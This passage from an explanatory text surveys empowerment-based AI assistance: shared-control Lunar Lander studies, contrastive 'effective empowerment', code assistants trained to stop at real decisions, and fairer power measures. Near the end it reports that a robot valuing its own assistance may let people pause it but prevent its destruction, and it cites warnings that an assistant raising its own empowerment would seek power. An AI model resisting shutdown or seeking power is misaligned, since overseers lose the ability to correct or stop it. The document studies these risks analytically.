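Goal inference failed when the robot moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, the robot got no new moves to learn from, and neither made progress. A robot that raises her empowerment moves the block away because the block restricts her. But a better goal-inferring robot could also have made progress by treating her waiting as evidence, as the pragmatic robots did in the cooking games. The test therefore shows that empowerment is robust to a wrong list of goals but slower than inference when the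 list is short and right.

Du and colleagues tested this with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, using the kind of shared control that Reddy and colleagues had developed. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so they simulated ten random flights from each position and used the variance of where the lander ended up instead. Each person played 50 games with a copilot trained with this bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus-trained copilot, compared with 17% with the other (p < 0.0001). The bonus-trained copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft.

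On a seven-point scale, people rated their control over the lander 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Some said the added stability came with less control over the side thrusters. Both copilots also received a reward for landing at the right place, although they couldn't see where it was. The study therefore supports adding empowerment to a task reward but not replacing the reward.

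### Influence over the distant future

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the maximum from the formula. Their "effective empowerment" measures how much the person's actions, as she actually chooses them, reveal about later states:

E(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[Σ γᵗ · I(aᴴₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

Here πᴴ and πᴿ are the human's and the robot's policies, and s⁺ is a randomly drawn future state, with states closer to the present more likely.

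To estimate this, they train neural networks to turn situations and future states into lists of numbers. The training is contrastive: it pushes the product of two lists up when the future state really followed the situation and down when the pair is mismatched. One network sees the person's action and another doesn't. The difference between their scores estimates, up to a constant,

log [P(future state | situation, her action) / P(future state | situation)]

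The robot receives this difference as its reward. If choosing the second door raises her chance of reaching the kitchen from 1/4 to 1, the reward is 2 bits. The robot has to observe her actions and their results, but it doesn't need a model of her goals.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link to the person's own reward. If J is her average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is close enough to 1, then

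J ≥ (e/β) · √E

The proof has two steps. First, the direct effect of any one action fades over a long enough horizon, so the person's action can predict the distant future only by revealing what she is trying to achieve. In this limit, effective empowerment can't exceed the information that her actions carry about her reward function. Second, a noisily rational person's actions carry such information only if some actions are worth more to her than others, which gives a lower bound on her reward.

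The theorem assumes that every state can be reached and that her reward function is drawn uniformly, so every part of the world is equally likely to matter to her. The guaranteed minimum also falls as she becomes more reliable, because very reliable people act differently for different goals even when little depends on which action they choose. If E is 0.1 in natural units, J is at least 0.39 when β is 2.2, but the minimum is only 0.09 when β is 10. Raising empowerment raises this minimum but doesn't necessarily raise her reward.

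In simulation, the contrastive method did about as well as AvE on a grid with two blocks, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than a robot that moved at random. The next table shows scores in the cooking game Overcooked, where the partner was a program trained to imitate people.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random robot |
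|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The reward-inference robot rarely beat random behaviour, so the scores don't show how empowerment compares with reward inference that works. In one episode, the empowerment robot waited until its partner had put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was already nearly full. The robot had no belief about the recipe, but waiting let its partner's choice determine what happened next.

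### Writing the obvious code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code. When the next few words of a program are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the result. The assistant should write those words and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

The training method cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is. It then trains the assistant on the longest stretch whose total probability stays above 2^(−η). In the simulated tests η was 0.32, which gives a threshold of about 80%. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.4, the running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.37, so the assistant learns to write three words and stop. The method needs no ratings from users.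 A language model wrote the training programs, making one attempt at each of 4,138 competition problems.

In tests on 554 problems with a language model playing the programmer, assistants trained this way raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained to imitate the programmer's text. Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study in which 18 people worked on a Python problem with two assistants. One was trained this way, and the other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

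| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Most people preferred the assistant that helped less often but whose suggestions fit better. By these averages, each person accepted about 17 of its suggestions and about 21 of the other assistant's. The figures don't show whether people solved more problems with the assistant they preferred. The study used a threshold of only about 6% because people in a pilot had liked it.

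The rule also protects evidence that the assistant never uses. A choice can't carry more information about θ than the uncertainty about the choice itself, so taking over a predictable step, such as making the pie crust, loses little information. But a predictable step may be critical, and an unpredictable one, such as naming a variable, may be unimportant. Suppose the threshold is 80% and she would have written a line differently one time in ten. The rule gives the same result whether a mistake means retyping the line or losing a database. The danger is small while she can reject suggestions, but it would grow if the assistant took predictable actions on its own, an extension that Ellis and colleagues propose.

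Measuring the agent's own empowerment may help to identify the steps that matter. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) finds that a language-model agent's empowerment correlates strongly with its performance on web and tool-use tasks, and that high-empowerment actions mark pivotal moments. It is important to distinguish the agent's empowerment from the person's, since Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would seek power.

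### What the robot no longer needs to know

A robot that protects a person's choices doesn't need the right list of goals. The bread robot in the earlier example had no feature for gluten and kept overruling the person's order. An empowering robot would have no reason to overrule her order, because doing so would leave her no influence over which loaf she gets. The approach also doesn't require her preferences to stay fixed or to fit a single reward function.

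Empowerment also measures how much control a confident robot takes from the person. In the block game, the confident literal robot left the person 0 bits of control over the final shape, and the pragmatic one left her 1 bit.

### Influence that nobody wants

Empowerment counts every effect equally, including effects that nobody cares about. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it, and the robot chooses between two settings. In the first, she can't reach any of the goals, but she can flip any of seven useless switches. Each step has eight possible results, counting no change, so her empowerment is 3 × log₂8 = 9 bits. In the second, the switches are frozen and she can reach any goal, so her empowerment is log₂13, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment picks the first setting, even though she can't reach her goal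 there and the robot can't learn anything about it from what happens.

Effective empowerment avoids this problem if she ignores the switches, since it is then 0 in the first setting and 2 bits in the second. But it has the opposite weakness. If the robot in the hall with four doors has only ever dealt with one person, who always goes to the kitchen, her choice is fully predictable and carries no information about where she will end up. Effective empowerment is then 0 whether every door is open or the kitchen is locked. The theorem avoids this weakness by averaging over people with all kinds of goals.

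Both measures also stay the same when a person's controls are swapped. Suppose a heater has one button for warmer and one for cooler, each of which works 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. If someone swaps the wires and the person keeps pressing the same buttons, her presses have as much influence as before, and the outcome still reveals 0.9 bits about which change she wanted. But she used to get what she wanted 90% of the time, and now she never does. A person would normally notice and switch buttons, but she can't if she gets only one try.

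Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure power by what a person can achieve:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over the possible goals g

C(g) is the probability that she would reach g if she tried, with later success counting for less. ζ is a number above 1, and the suggested value is 2. Four goals she can reach for certain still give 2 bits, but useless switches add nothing and the crossed wires remove all her power.

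This measure also accounts for her mistakes. If her β is 2.2 and ζ is 2, the best menu has about eight options. With more, she picks the wrong one so often that her power falls, whereas ordinary empowerment keeps rising with every option added. To use this measure, the robot again needs a list of possible goals and a model of how she would pursue each one, but it doesn't need a belief about which goal is hers.

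### Help that closes doors

Many things that people want leave them with fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. The couple will have less choice of where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason. The same conflict exists on the grid. In a middle cell, a person can stay or move in four directions, so her one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits, compared with 1.58 bits in a corner. If her goal is in the corner, every robot that counts only options will assign a lower value to her reaching it than to her staying in the middle.

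Heitzig and Potham argue that a robot using their measure would eventually carry out a person's irreversible order, because otherwise she couldn't attain a goal that requires it, but that it would first ask her to confirm. In their model, a person who errs 10% of the time chooses between two irreversible actions, and the robot starts again if her answers disagree. With a discount of 0.99 per step, her capability under their formula is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so one confirmation is best. The robot therefore has a reason to wait for a second choice even though it has no belief about her goal.

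Shutdown is a harder case for this reply. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to let people pause it in most cases but prevent them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. A robot that doesn't infer goals can therefore still resist correction if it counts its own assistance as part of people's power.

Protecting one person's options can also reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander to randomly generated grids. An assistant trained to empower the user left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities. For assistants that inferred the user's goal, the range was 49% to 96%, with the highest figure coming from those that could freeze the bystander. Training an assistant to raise the sum of both people's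 empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, but the user earned significantly less reward.

### Protected choices that teach the robot nothing

An empowering robot may be no better at predicting a person's next choice after watching a thousand earlier ones. With options A and B, it misses the extra 0.1 per round that a robot can gain by learning to correct the person's mistakes, but it also never overrules her because of a wrong model.

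Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, because goal inference was faster whenever it worked. Heitzig and Potham describe one way to do this, in which the robot updates a belief about the person's goals and weights each goal in the sum by its probability. The speed of learning then determines how much the robot behaves like a player in an assistance game rather than a pure empowerer.

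This gives the robot a use for the choices it protects, but it also brings back the danger that a confident robot will restrict the person's choices. If the robot in the hall gives each room the same weight, locking every door except the kitchen's reduces her measured power by 2 bits. Once the robot is 97% sure that she wants the kitchen, locking the other three reduces it by only 0.04 bits, and a small convenience could outweigh that. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum weight for every goal, but the robot would then be slower to help someone who does want the kitchen every time.
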